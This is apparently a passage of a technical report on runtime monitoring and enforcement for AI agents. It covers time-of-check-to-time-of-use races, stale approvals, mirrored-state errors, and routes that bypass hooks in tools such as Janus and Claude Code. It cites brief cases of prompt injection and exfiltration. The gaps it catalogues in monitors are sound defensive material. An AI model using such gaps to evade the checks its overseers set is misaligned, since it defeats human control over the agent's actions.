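2. Suppose *M* has accepted some run τ at every step, and the action *a* can come next. Because *a* is only observable, condition (ii) requires *M* to accept τ*a* as well.
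3. By induction, *M* accepts every finite run that can happen. Every infinite run in *U* also gets through, because all its finite beginnings do.
4. By condition (iii), the possible runs that get through are exactly those the policy permits. All of them get through, so the policy permits every possible run: *P* ∩ *U* = *U*.

A purely observing monitor can therefore enforce only policies that no possible run violates. "Never delete `/tmp/build`" is such a policy if the agent cannot delete the folder, but then the monitor contributes nothing. This holds even if *M* recognises every violation, so better detection would not help.

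In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2015) sort actions into four classes, according to whether the monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or do neither. They prove that if it can do neither for any action, the only enforceable property is the one that every sequence of actions satisfies. They also prove that more control over an action never makes an enforceable policy unenforceable. Turning a notification into a request for permission may therefore widen the range of enforceable policies but cannot narrow it, at least in a model that ignores the effects of waiting for a reply.

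An asynchronous monitor that can kill a process falls between Basin and colleagues' two classes, since it may stop later actions. If its delay has a firm upper limit, it can enforce a looser policy by acting early. Suppose the process always dies within 300 milliseconds of the deletion that triggers the kill, and `rm` never deletes more than two files per millisecond. Then `rm` can delete at most 600 more files before the process dies. By triggering the kill at the 400th deletion, the monitor can guarantee that `rm` deletes no more than 1,000 files.

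A monitor that gives this guarantee isn't transparent, because it may kill a run that would have stopped at 900 files. Even if the first deletion triggers the kill, about 600 files may be lost, so this monitor could not enforce a ban on all deletions. The guarantee also requires firm limits on both the delay and the deletion speed.

### Observing one action to control another

An asynchronous notice can still support enforcement if the monitor uses it to decide whether to block a later action. In Basin and colleagues' login policy, the monitor can only observe the failure, but it can block the login. With this observe-then-gate pattern, an agent has to wait only before the few actions that could complete a violation.

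Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and sometimes looks things up in `customers.csv`, a file that must not leave the company. The operator's policy is that a person must approve any message the agent sends after reading the file. An asynchronous hook reports file reads to the monitor, which records whether the agent has read `customers.csv`. A synchronous hook in front of the email tool checks that record before each message and, if the agent has read the file, holds the message for approval. The policy passes the test because the monitor can stop the send, which is the action that would complete the violation.

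The pattern does not prevent the file from being read. If the policy were "never open `customers.csv`", the read itself would violate it, and an asynchronous notice would arrive too late to stop the read.

Checking fewer actions synchronously can save a lot of time. If the agent reads 2,000 files and sends ten messages in a day, and each check takes 50 milliseconds, synchronous checks on every read and send would add about 100 seconds of waiting, while checking only the messages would add half a second.

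The weak point is the delay between the read and the monitor's record of it. In Basin and colleagues' model, the monitor records an only-observable action in time to account for it at the next step, but a real asynchronous notice may wait in a queue. The table below compares two runs with invented times.

| Event | Prompt notice | Late notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads `customers.csv` | 0 ms | 0 ms |
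| Agent asks to send a message | 250 ms | 250 ms |
| Monitor records the read | 40 ms | 400 ms |
| Email hook checks the record at 250 ms | Finds the read | Finds no read |
| Result | Message held for approval | Message sent |

In the second run, the email hook met all three conditions for blocking, yet the message left the company. The agent read the file before sending the message, but the monitor received the two events in the opposite order. The policy allows sending a message before reading the file, so the monitor's decision was correct for the order it received.

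The timing condition therefore now applies to the read. Let *d* be the time from the read until the monitor has recorded it, and *g* the time from the read until the email hook checks the record. The gate works only if *d* < *g*. This gap *g* may be several seconds if the model has to produce a new tool call between reading and sending, or a few milliseconds if one script does both or two tools run at the same time.

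To remove the race, the operator can make the gate wait for the monitor to catch up. When the agent asks to send a message, the system adds a marker to the queue that carries the read notices, and the gate holds the message until the monitor reaches the marker. By then, the monitor has processed every earlier notice. This works if the system queues each notice before the read returns any data to the agent, keeps the queue in order, and reports any notices it drops. If it has dropped any, the gate should hold the message, because a missing notice may have reported a read that would block it.

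Cassar and colleagues describe published forms of both ideas. One design pauses only at transactions, which resembles observe-then-gate. The other, "asynchronous monitoring with checkpoints", makes chosen parts of the system stop at set points until the monitor catches up. For an agent, either pause would have to come before the message is sent. In 2015, Cassar and Francalanza knew of no tool that combined synchronous and asynchronous monitoring in a single run. Two years later, detectEr offered both designs, the only one of the eight tools in Cassar and colleagues' survey to do so.

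A single yes-or-no record is crude because, after one read, the monitor holds every message, even those unrelated to customers. Tether, a monitor for agents that run shell commands, tracks sensitivity more finely (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026). It gives each file a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and keeps another for the agent's working memory. Printing a sensitive file into the agent's context raises the memory label. Copying the file passes its label to the copy and leaves the memory label unchanged.

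In one example, an agent uploads a public status report to GitHub, copies a sensitive inventory file over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but the copy changes the report's label to "sensitive", so Tether denies the second upload. A filter that checked only the text of each command could not distinguish the two uploads. A local proxy holds each network request until the policy check finishes, which makes the upload controllable. Tether also holds back changes to files.

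Tether infers these labels from system calls, which don't show exactly what a program does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing transfers that the tracing covers. Sistla and colleagues tested a single policy on two benchmarks for coding agents. Their figures exclude runs that relied on untraced services, such as databases and background programs, and attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data. On the remaining runs, Tether blocked every attack, and it wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

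### Where agents depart from the models

The models treat a run as a single sequence of indivisible actions, but an agent may run several tools at once, and one tool call may involve thousands of system calls. The formal results in *Agenra* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls before execution, assume that calls run one at a time. An operator who relies on such a proof should either run the calls one by one or show that running them together can't change the outcome.

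The models also assume that the monitor receives every relevant action. Schneider warns that the two-state machine enforces the intended rule only if "Send" covers every way the program can send a message, including those deep in the system. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect, among them direct network connections, background processes and tasks handed to a scheduler. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers checks only the calls that pass through it. According to the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design it considers except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. The test workload covered only four of the paths, so most of these findings come from analysis of the designs rather than measurement.

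An operator can also close a path instead of monitoring it. In some designs Toyoda and colleagues describe, the agent's environment blocks direct network connections, so traffic has to go through the gateway. In Basin and colleagues' terms, closing a path removes runs from *U*. If this removes every run that would break the policy, the policy holds without a monitor, so it doesn't matter whether a monitor can intervene or only observe.

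Definition 1 also requires the checking program to reach the right answer, but it doesn't limit how long that takes or specify how the system intercepts actions. Like Anderson, Schneider requires a tamper-proof monitor, and the reports it receives must be protected too. These assumptions are reasonable for a small kernel check that looks up a file name, but much harder to meet when another language model has to decide whether an email contains personal information.

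Ray's theory separates rules that software can check exactly, such as a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, from rules that need a fallible judge. For the second kind, the operator has to trade missed violations against blocked harmless actions. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate using a small language model cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

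Blocking an action can also lead the agent to try something else. The classical models don't include this response. They describe which sequences of actions a monitor lets through, and a refusal only ends the run or removes one action from it. When Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. Recordings of an agent running without a gate therefore can't show how safe it will be once the gate is in place.

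## When the facts change between check and use

Even if a hook fires before the commit point, makes the agent wait and fails closed, the agent can still delete the wrong file. Waiting pauses only the program that made the request, so other programs may change the facts behind an approval before the action takes effect. The fourth condition for enforcement is therefore that those facts must still be true when the action commits.

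### Janus

Garfinkel met this problem while building Janus, a sandbox for Linux. A sandbox confines a program to the files and network connections that a policy allows. Janus has a small module inside the kernel, which intercepts system calls, and a separate program outside the kernel, which reads the policy and makes the decisions. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, four things happen:

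1. The system call enters the kernel, where a hook passes control to the Janus module.
2. The module puts the calling process to sleep and notifies the decision program.
3. The decision program asks the module for the details of the call, checks them against the policy and answers "allow" or "deny".
4. On "allow", the kernel resumes the call as normal. On "deny", it abandons the call and the process receives an error.

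This is a synchronous hook placed before the action. But the check happens outside the kernel, and the kernel carries out the call afterwards, as a separate step. Garfinkel outlines what can go wrong between them:

1. Janus approves an operation that depends on something other programs can change.
2. That thing changes, so the same operation would now do something the policy forbids.
3. The kernel performs the operation and grants access that Janus never approved.

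The result is a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on timing. Security researchers call this kind "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU).

The facts can change between check and use without an attacker. Suppose a build server keeps each day's files in a separate folder, and a link (a file-system entry that stands for another file or folder) named `current` points to the newest folder. Late on Monday, an agent asks to delete that day's faulty report, using the path `current/report.txt`. The times below are invented.

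| Time | What happens | Where `current` points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The agent's process requests the deletion and goes to sleep | Monday's folder |
| 40 ms | The monitor follows the link and finds Monday's report | Monday's folder |
| 100 ms | A scheduled job finishes the new build and moves the link | Tuesday's folder |
| 300 ms | The monitor answers "allow" | Tuesday's folder |
| 301 ms | The kernel follows the link and deletes Tuesday's report | Tuesday's folder |

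The monitor was right about Monday's report, and the text of the request never changed.

Links are one of several kinds of shared state that Garfinkel lists. A relative path, which gives a file's location starting from the current folder, can lead somewhere else after another process moves that folder. A file name passed to the kernel sits in the program's own memory, and anything sharing that memory can change the name after the monitor reads it. Threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, may also share a current folder or a list of open files, so one thread can change what another thread's pending request refers to. Janus did not support multi-threaded programs because of these difficulties. In 2007, the security researcher Robert Watson confirmed that such races affected system call monitors already in use.

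### Tying the check to the action

Garfinkel points out that a monitor can't solve this problem by following every link first and checking the file at the end of it, because a link can change again after the monitor has followed it. He also considers three rules that restrict how programs may create, rename or follow links. Each leaves a gap, and he concludes that restrictions alone do not seem to offer a general solution. The remedies that work ensure that the monitor and the kernel deal with the same thing.

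To keep arguments from changing after the check, the Janus module copies file names and network addresses into kernel memory as soon as it intercepts a call. The decision program and the kernel both read that copy, which the sandboxed program cannot alter. The kernel already copies simple numbers on entry, so the module doesn't have to. The copying takes up about a quarter of the module's code, which is under 2,000 lines. Garfinkel chose this method mainly because it is easy to verify. However, the kernel now accepts arguments from its own memory, so a mistake in the module could give a program access to memory it should never reach.

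Copying a name keeps the name from changing, but what it refers to can still change. In the build example, an exact copy of `current/report.txt` would still have referred to Tuesday's report.

A check inside the kernel can cover that case. Linux follows the links in the path before it calls a security module's `inode_unlink` hook, so the module checks the file that the kernel is about to delete. Garfinkel, writing while these modules were still in preparation, thought that a modest amount of extra kernel code could eliminate the file races. But a language model that evaluates an agent's intent still has to run outside the kernel, so the facts can change between its check and the kernel's action.

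The third remedy is a trusted proxy. The sandboxed program cannot access the file system directly, so it asks the proxy to open files. The proxy checks the request and opens the file itself, using a sequence of operations that other programs cannot redirect. Garfinkel reports promising early experiments and notes that a proxy also solves the problem of changing arguments.

### A Linux hook that waits but cannot enforce

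Seccomp user notification shows that pausing a program to inspect its actions is not enough to enforce a policy. When a program makes a chosen system call, the Linux kernel suspends the program and notifies a supervisor, usually a more privileged program, which can inspect the call before replying. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy".

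If the supervisor tells the kernel to continue, the kernel runs the original call with whatever arguments are in the program's memory at that point. Something else may have rewritten them while the program was suspended, so the supervisor can't rely on the call running with the arguments it checked. A refusal is reliable, because the kernel returns an error and never runs the call.

The manual lists two acceptable uses. The supervisor can perform the action itself and return the result, as when a container manager mounts a disk for a program that lacks permission to do so. Here the supervisor is again a trusted proxy, and since Linux 5.9 it can also open a file and pass the open file to the program. Alternatively, the supervisor can reply "continue" if the kernel or another security mechanism is certain to block any unsafe version of the call, in which case that mechanism enforces the restriction.

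Even reading the request can go wrong, because a signal may interrupt the suspended program, which then abandons the call and reuses the memory for something else. According to the manual, the supervisor must confirm that the call is still pending after each read from that memory and before using the data.

### Races in the record

An operator who only wants a log still faces these races. They can mislead intrusion detection systems, which watch a machine for signs of an attack, and Garfinkel considers those systems' position "in some ways more difficult" than a sandbox's. A passive observer has to interpret whatever calls occur, however quickly they arrive, while a sandbox can refuse calls that would make later ones hard to interpret and does not risk receiving more than it can analyse.

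If the monitor in the build example logged the file it looked up, the log would show that the agent deleted Monday's report. Someone relying on it would restore the wrong file from the backup, and Tuesday's would stay missing. An asynchronous monitor can make the opposite mistake by following the link only after the deletion, when it may lead to a folder the agent never touched. A log is more trustworthy if the kernel identifies the file it acted on.

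### Longer gaps for agents

A tool call resembles a request to a proxy, because the model cannot edit a call it has already sent. But the call usually refers to things outside the agent software, such as a web page, a script or a customer's account, and these can change while the call waits. The wait may be much longer than in Janus, especially if a person has to approve the action.

Suppose other people edit a shared file at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance that it changes between the check and the action depends on the length of the gap.

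| What fills the gap | Length | Chance that the file changes |
|---|---|---|
| A simple software check | 50 milliseconds | 0.001% |
| A model working out its next step | 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| A person who answers after an hour | 1 hour | 63% |
| A person who answers the next morning | 12 hours | Over 99.9% |

A slow synchronous monitor still holds the action back, but its verdict is more likely to be out of date. These odds also assume that changes are accidental, and an adversary who can choose when to make a change needs only one opportunity.

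Until recently, few researchers had measured gaps between check and use in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and placed only two in the check-to-use category.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this problem in agents. They labelled by hand 66 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, each requiring at least two tool calls, and found 56 in which one call reads something and a later call assumes it has not changed. A race is possible in all 56, but in most of them it may never cause a problem.

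Their most effective defence combined two dependent calls into one tool, so the agent software could run both without returning to the model in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Other programs could still act during that gap, and the method only works when software can go from the first result to the next action without the model's judgement.

The other two defences had less effect. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which relied on descriptions of the tools, caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed,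 so the figures may differ for current agents.

### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

A browser agent looks at a page, spends some seconds deciding what to do, and then clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a harmless case of the page changing before the click. On the Forbes homepage, an advert loads late and covers part of the article the agent was about to open, so the agent clicks the advert instead.

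The study tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages, which changed on a fixed schedule, and on five real websites. There were three kinds of change: the layout shifted, a value such as a price or stock count changed, or something like a one-time password expired. All ten agents failed on at least one kind, and seven failed in all 14 cases.

The three agents that withstood layout changes identify a button by its place in the page's code, whereas the others click at a position on the screen. If the button has gone, an action by one of these three usually fails instead of hitting something else. This didn't help when the button stayed but its meaning changed. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked, and all ten agents got this wrong.

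As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page while the model was thinking. Just before the agent acts, a validator checks that record and, if the page has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The number of failed cases fell from 14 to none, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, presumably because a warning doesn't give the model a newer view of the page.

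The result is stronger evidence of safety than of usefulness, because the test counted wrong actions, and an agent that stopped at every change would also have scored zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshing adverts and other harmless updates can cause needless pauses. A gap of about 0.13 seconds also remains between the final check and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. To close that gap, they propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and carry it out only if the condition still holds.

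### Approvals that outlast what was approved

The tool call itself is the easiest part of an approval to protect. When a call needs approval, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business agents, stores the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to. Once someone approves, the system resumes from this stored copy, so the parameters cannot change in the meantime. Janus protected its arguments in much the same way. But the outside world can still change during the wait, and because the agent in this design carries on with other tasks, it may itself change something the approver relied on.

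If the approved command runs a script, the script can change while the text of the command stays the same. According to *exec approvals*, the agent software OpenClaw ties an approval to the working folder, the exact arguments and, where it can identify one, a single script file. If that file changes before the command runs, OpenClaw refuses to run the command. According to GitLab's advisory database, the first version of this protection, in March 2026, missed some types of script, and a complete fix followed two days later. OpenClaw still calls the file check "intentionally best-effort".

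Binding one file leaves out everything else that the command reads. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how much this matters in ordinary software development. He took 20 public code repositories, picked a file in each that someone might be asked to approve, such as a deployment script, and traced which other files a run would read. A run would read between 2 and 44 files, including the approved one. Of the 5,251 commits (saved sets of changes) he examined, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads, and 296 of those left the approved file unchanged.

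The table applies his counts to a standing approval, one meant to remain valid while work on the project continues.

| What the approval is tied to | Commits after which it asks again | Relevant commits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The approved file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

Tying the approval to every file the run reads means asking for approval again after about one commit in ten, which many teams could probably accept. The share of missed changes varies a lot between projects. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 changes, and without it the share falls from 55% to 44%. None of these changes came from an attack, so the figures measure how often an approval goes stale in normal work, not how often harm follows.

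The hard part is deciding which files belong on the list. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to produce the binding for four tasks. The agents computed the digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file does, correctly in 61 of 62 records. But in 16 runs of the same cloud deployment task, they chose five different sets of files. Two of those records left out all 42 files that define what the deployment creates, and nothing in either record showed that they were missing. Hossen advises having the checker calculate the digest and treating the agent's list only as a proposal, to be tested against something more reliable, such as the inputs that the deployment tool reports. The run must then use the same content that the checker verified, because the files could otherwise change between the check and the run.

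### Facts that live elsewhere

Some approvals depend on facts that no file list would cover. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. If the company blocks the vendor before the agent does so, the approval should no longer count, even though the invoice, the agent and the command are unchanged.

The EffectMatch system ties each approval to a particular version of the task's data, gives it an expiry time and lets the agent use it only once. If the data has changed, the approval is void. In 618 undisturbed runs of 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct result. It accepted no wrong result when the researchers made the agent's tools omit or repeat a change. These tests covered faulty results, not stale approvals, so they are only indirect evidence for the approval rules.

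Deciding how much detail to tie an approval to takes judgement. In an exercise from UT Austin lecture slides, an automated tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students when one score changes after the approval. An approval tied to the number of students would still be valid, since there are still 120, but one tied to a digest of the score file would not. The slides recommend that an approval cover the exact content, targets and preconditions, and that the tool check them again just before acting.

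Even if a check runs just before an action, the facts can change in between. EffectMatch closes this gap inside a database by locking the relevant tables before it reads them and keeping them locked until the change commits. If the vendor's status is in one of those tables, nobody can block the vendor during that time. An operator can't lock another company's database. The closest substitute is to put the condition into the request, for example "buy this ticket if it costs no more than $600", and have the seller's system test it as part of the sale. EffectMatch attaches such conditions to web requests where the service supports them. Where the service doesn't, the operator can only shorten the gap.

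## When the monitor's picture of the system is wrong

In the build-server example, the monitor looked up the right file and the link moved afterwards. A monitor can also reach the wrong verdict when nothing changes during the check, if its information was already wrong. A fifth condition for enforcement is therefore that the monitor's information about the system must be correct when it checks the action.

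Monitors often rely on mirrored state, their own copy or reconstruction of facts that the monitored system holds. For example, a monitor might keep a list of a program's open files and update it whenever the program opens or closes one. If the monitor misses or misreads one of these events, its list no longer matches the files that are actually open, and later events may not reveal the difference.

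### The socket case

Garfinkel describes an error of this kind in Janus. A Linux program communicates over a network through sockets, and it refers to its sockets and open files by numbers called descriptors. In his example, the policy lets a web server bind a socket to port 80, claiming that port for incoming traffic, only if the socket uses the TCP protocol. The server may create sockets for another protocol, UDP, to look up internet addresses, but may not bind them.

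A request to bind a socket identifies it only by its descriptor, so Janus had to get the socket's protocol another way. It recorded the protocol when the program created the socket and looked it up later. This required no change to the operating system and avoided a query on each request. However, a program can also duplicate a descriptor, so that a second number refers to the same socket, and the developers had not accounted for every call that does this.

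| Moment | Descriptor 7 in the kernel | Descriptor 7 in Janus's record |
|---|---|---|
| The program creates a socket as number 7 | TCP | TCP |
| The program reuses number 7 for a duplicate of a UDP socket | UDP | TCP |
| The program asks to bind number 7 | UDP, which the policy forbids | TCP, which the policy allows |

Janus allowed the request. One program made all the calls in order and waited for each answer, so there was no race, and a faster monitor would have made the same mistake.

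Programmers with long Unix experience wrote this code. Several other people read it without noticing the problem, which was found only during a rewrite some years later. Reviewers may have missed it because the code that was there worked, and the error was a missing call.

The developers changed Janus to read the socket's type from the kernel whenever it needed it, rather than track every call that duplicates a descriptor. The kernel had always stored the type, but they had overlooked the interface for reading it. A query also keeps working if a later kernel adds another way to duplicate descriptors, whereas a list of such calls would need updating.

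Garfinkel concludes that a monitor should avoid copying the operating system's state and policies should depend on as little state as possible. But some record-keeping is unavoidable. Janus had to record which processes it was monitoring, and a rule such as "No Send after FileRead" depends on history that the kernel doesn't normally keep. The record behind the customer-file policy is fairly safe because it changes only once, from "no" to "yes", so the monitor can wrongly allow a message only if it misses the read. The monitor should fetch current facts that the system already holds, such as a socket's type, when it needs them.

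### Interpreting a path a second time

A monitor that duplicates the system's logic may also draw a different conclusion from the same data. In Garfinkel's example, a policy lists `/tmp/foo` while a program asks for `../foo`, so Janus has to convert the requested path to a standard form to compare the two.

Which file a path leads to depends on more than the path's text. If the path ends in a link, the monitor has to know whether to follow it. Two processes may have different root directories, so the same path can lead them to different files. On Linux, `/proc/self` shows each process information about itself, so a monitor that looks up a path there on a program's behalf finds its own details instead of the program's.

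Janus first did the conversion outside the kernel and overlooked some of these cases. In the later version, its kernel module called the kernel's own conversion function from within the monitored process. This removed several hundred lines from the program that made the decisions, and Janus's interpretation then changed whenever the kernel's did.

It matters that the function runs inside the monitored process. Solaris, another Unix system, had a call for converting paths, but Garfinkel warns that it was not foolproof, because a monitor and the program it watches may have different views of the file system.

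### Routes without a hook

Even a monitor with perfect information can miss an action that no hook reports. Garfinkel distinguishes direct routes to a resource, such as the system calls for opening and deleting files, from indirect ones. Monitoring tools usually guard the direct routes carefully but often overlook the indirect ones.

A program that isn't allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, if the system saves a crashed program's memory to disk. A process can receive a file that another process has already opened, without asking to open it. A background service with wider access may look something up on a program's behalf.

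Checking each process separately may not be enough either. Suppose one process can read sensitive data, another can access the network, and neither can do both. If they can exchange files or share memory, the first can pass the data to the second, which can send it out without either process exceeding its own permissions. A team of agents with different permissions and a shared folder raises the same problem.

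When an interface has many entry points, Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor applies to all of them. Garfinkel advises identifying every way a process can reach or change a resource, alone or with other processes, and writing down the design's assumptions, because a new version of the operating system may break them. Toyoda and colleagues do part of this for agents by listing 15 paths.

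### How much current tools intercept

*Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether current tools can intercept every system call. It examines two recent tools, zpoline and lazypoline. Each loads a library into the monitored program and replaces the instructions that start system calls with jumps to the monitor's code. This is much faster than having the kernel stop the program at every call.

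Neither tool intercepted every call. Calls that a program makes before the library loads are not intercepted, and even `ls`, a small program that lists a folder's contents, makes more than 100 of them. Both tools also missed the few requests, such as reading the clock, that Linux can answer without entering the kernel. A program could also start another without the library, which the researchers first noticed when one of their own test programs did so by accident.

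They built a replacement called K23, which works in stages:

1. Before deployment, K23 runs the program on ordinary inputs and records which instructions make system calls.
2. In deployment, a separate tracing process intercepts every call from the program's first instruction.
3. Once K23's library has loaded, the tracing process hands over what it has learned, such as which files are open, and detaches.
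4. The library redirects the instructions recorded earlier, and a slower kernel mechanism catches calls from any others.

The handover in the third stage also protects the monitor's mirrored state. Without it, a monitor that started late would have no record of files the program had already opened.

Gómez Moreno and colleagues compared the tools on nine faults, including missed calls and damage to the monitored program. zpoline avoided four of them, lazypoline three and K23 all nine. K23 intercepted nearly every call and still kept about 98% of normal performance on web servers and databases, while the slower kernel mechanism alone kept 57%.

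The researchers compiled the list of faults and designed K23 to avoid them, so the comparison doesn't rule out other faults. K23 is a prototype for Linux on one family of processors. Its library shares memory with the program it monitors, and the researchers assume that a separate mechanism protects the library's internal data. K23 alone therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

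Intercepting every request only ensures that the monitor receives them all. K23 would have reported the duplicated descriptor to Janus, but Janus would still have needed code to interpret it.

### What the text of a command leaves out

A hook on an agent's shell tool receives the text of a command, but the shell determines what runs. It fills in variables, expands abbreviations and starts programs, which may read further instructions from files. A monitor that predicts the outcome from the text duplicates the shell's logic, much as Janus duplicated the kernel's.

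Claude Code's filter for choosing which commands trigger a hook has to predict which commands a line would run, which is why Anthropic calls it best-effort. If Claude Code can't determine this, it runs the hook anyway, so this kind of uncertainty leads to an extra check.

Anthropic directs operators to the permission system for hard rules, and that system interprets more of the line. It splits combined commands, finds commands nested inside others, and ignores certain wrappers, such as a time limit around a command. When it can't fully interpret a command, it asks the user to approve it rather than assuming that it only reads data. It also asks for approval when a line changes folder and then writes to a file whose location Claude Code can't determine.

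These rules still match text. According to Anthropic, a rule against a shell command covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the same program can start in other ways. Anthropic also calls patterns that restrict a command's arguments "fragile". If an operator wants a download program to contact only one website, the address may be in a variable that the shell fills in later, or the website may redirect the request to a destination that cannot be determined from the command. A network restriction enforced outside the command avoids this problem because it applies to the connection itself.

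File rules have a similar limit. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file directly. To block such scripts, Anthropic recommends its sandbox, in which the operating system enforces the restriction. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox also covers any scripts and programs that a command starts.

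A sandbox can rely on mirrored state too. Anthropic's sandbox protects sensitive files in a code repository, such as scripts that run automatically. On macOS, it checks these protections at every write. On Linux, it builds a list of protected locations once, at launch, and the list does not cover repositories that the agent creates later in the session. The list reliably covers the project's top folder, so starting a new session inside the new repository should restore the protection.

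Claude Code converts the paths given to its file tools to absolute ones before hooks run, so a hook doesn't have to handle different spellings of the same location. But Windows paths still arrive with backslashes, so a hook that searches them for `/src/` never finds a match and lets the call proceed. Anthropic recommends converting the separators before comparing.

When Claude requests a path that is a link, the permission system checks both that path and the file it points to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. An operator writing a similar check could do the same, which favours refusal in ambiguous cases.

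### Which folder the agent is in

Even a short command can be ambiguous if the monitor has the wrong folder. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the project path stays at the folder where the session started, while the `cwd` (current working directory) field changes as the agent moves between folders.

Suppose an agent starts in `/work/app`, moves to a second copy of the project in `/work/app-test`, and asks to delete `build`. A hook that adds `build` to the project path would check `/work/app/build`, while the shell would delete `/work/app-test/build`. Both folders exist, so the hook would not detect the mistake.

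CwdChanged, an event that fires when a shell command changes the agent's folder, covers only the main conversation. A monitor that relied on it to track the folder could miss moves by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task, which would repeat Janus's socket error. The hook can instead read `cwd` from the input it receives with each call, which is much like asking the kernel. But `cwd` gives the folder before the command runs, so the hook still has to interpret a command that changes folder partway through.

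Some actions never trigger a tool hook. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code normally inserts its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a PreToolUse hook on file reading doesn't run. A permission rule against reading the file still applies. When a user types the name of a skill (a stored set of instructions), Claude Code doesn't call the tool that loads skills for the model, but a hook on a separate event, UserPromptExpansion, can block the skill. On Windows, the agent may run commands through PowerShell instead of Bash, the usual Unix shell, so Anthropic advises operators to cover both. These gaps all have documented remedies, but operators can apply them only if they know the gaps exist.

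### Rebuilding state from a log

An asynchronous monitor is more prone to all of these errors because the system keeps running before the monitor processes an event. If the monitor then queries the kernel, it gets the current state, which may differ from the state when the action happened. Unless the event includes the relevant facts, the monitor has to rebuild them from earlier events.

In an invented example, an agent moves to `/work/app` (event 1), moves to `/tmp` (event 2), and deletes `build` (event 3). The table shows which folder the monitor identifies as deleted.

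| What reaches the monitor | Folder in the monitor's record | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Events 1, 2, 3 | `/tmp/build` | Yes |
| Events 1, 3 | `/work/app/build` | No |
| Events 2, 1, 3 | `/work/app/build` | No |
| Event 3 alone, with the agent's current folder included | `/tmp/build` | Yes |

One lost event can also affect many later verdicts. If the monitor misses a change of directory, it will resolve every relative path incorrectly until it next receives the agent's location. If a log loses one event in 10,000 on average, at random, the chance that 10,000 events all arrive is about 37%. Many lost events would make no difference, but the monitor has no way to identify the ones that do.

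Agent software can also deliver reports out of order. When Claude makes several tool calls in parallel, Claude Code runs their PostToolUse hooks concurrently, so a logging script may record a later action before an earlier one. Claude Code can also list the files that a shell command changed, but the list may miss a change or include one made by another process. Anthropic recommends using the list to find what to review, not to enforce a policy.

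*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that records an agent's traffic with its model and, separately, the system activity of the agent and the processes it starts. A program outside the kernel then reconstructs which process started which, and which file each descriptor refers to. The program connects an action to a model response if the action comes from the agent's processes, contains matching names or addresses, or happens within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

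In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led an agent to send out a system file. The monitoring tool reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model correctly identified the sequence as an attack. The average slowdown across three tasks was 2.9%. The tool's account of events is useful to an investigator, but the connections in it are inferences.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that those inferences fail when an agent's action takes effect later through another process. For example, an agent may give the system's scheduler a job to run an hour later. The agent's process didn't start the job directly, and the time window has passed, so the log shows an unexplained action by the scheduler.

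AgentLoupe labels each new prompt sent to the model and stores the label in the kernel. The label passes to the processes the agent starts, the files it writes and the network connections it uses. When the scheduler opens a file that the agent wrote, the scheduler's process also receives the label, so the monitor can trace the job to the original prompt. AgentLoupe also records calls that duplicate descriptors, which Janus missed. It marks incomplete messages and restores the order of events that arrive through separate channels.

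Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two delayed or cross-session attacks and traced both to their origin. The tool slowed three ordinary tasks by between 4.5% and 8%. The researchers have not yet measured how often its labels are wrong. A label may spread to unrelated work, or get lost if information moves by a route the tool doesn't track. The labels are therefore still mirrored state, although AgentLoupe updates them inside the kernel as events happen, which leaves less to reconstruct afterwards.

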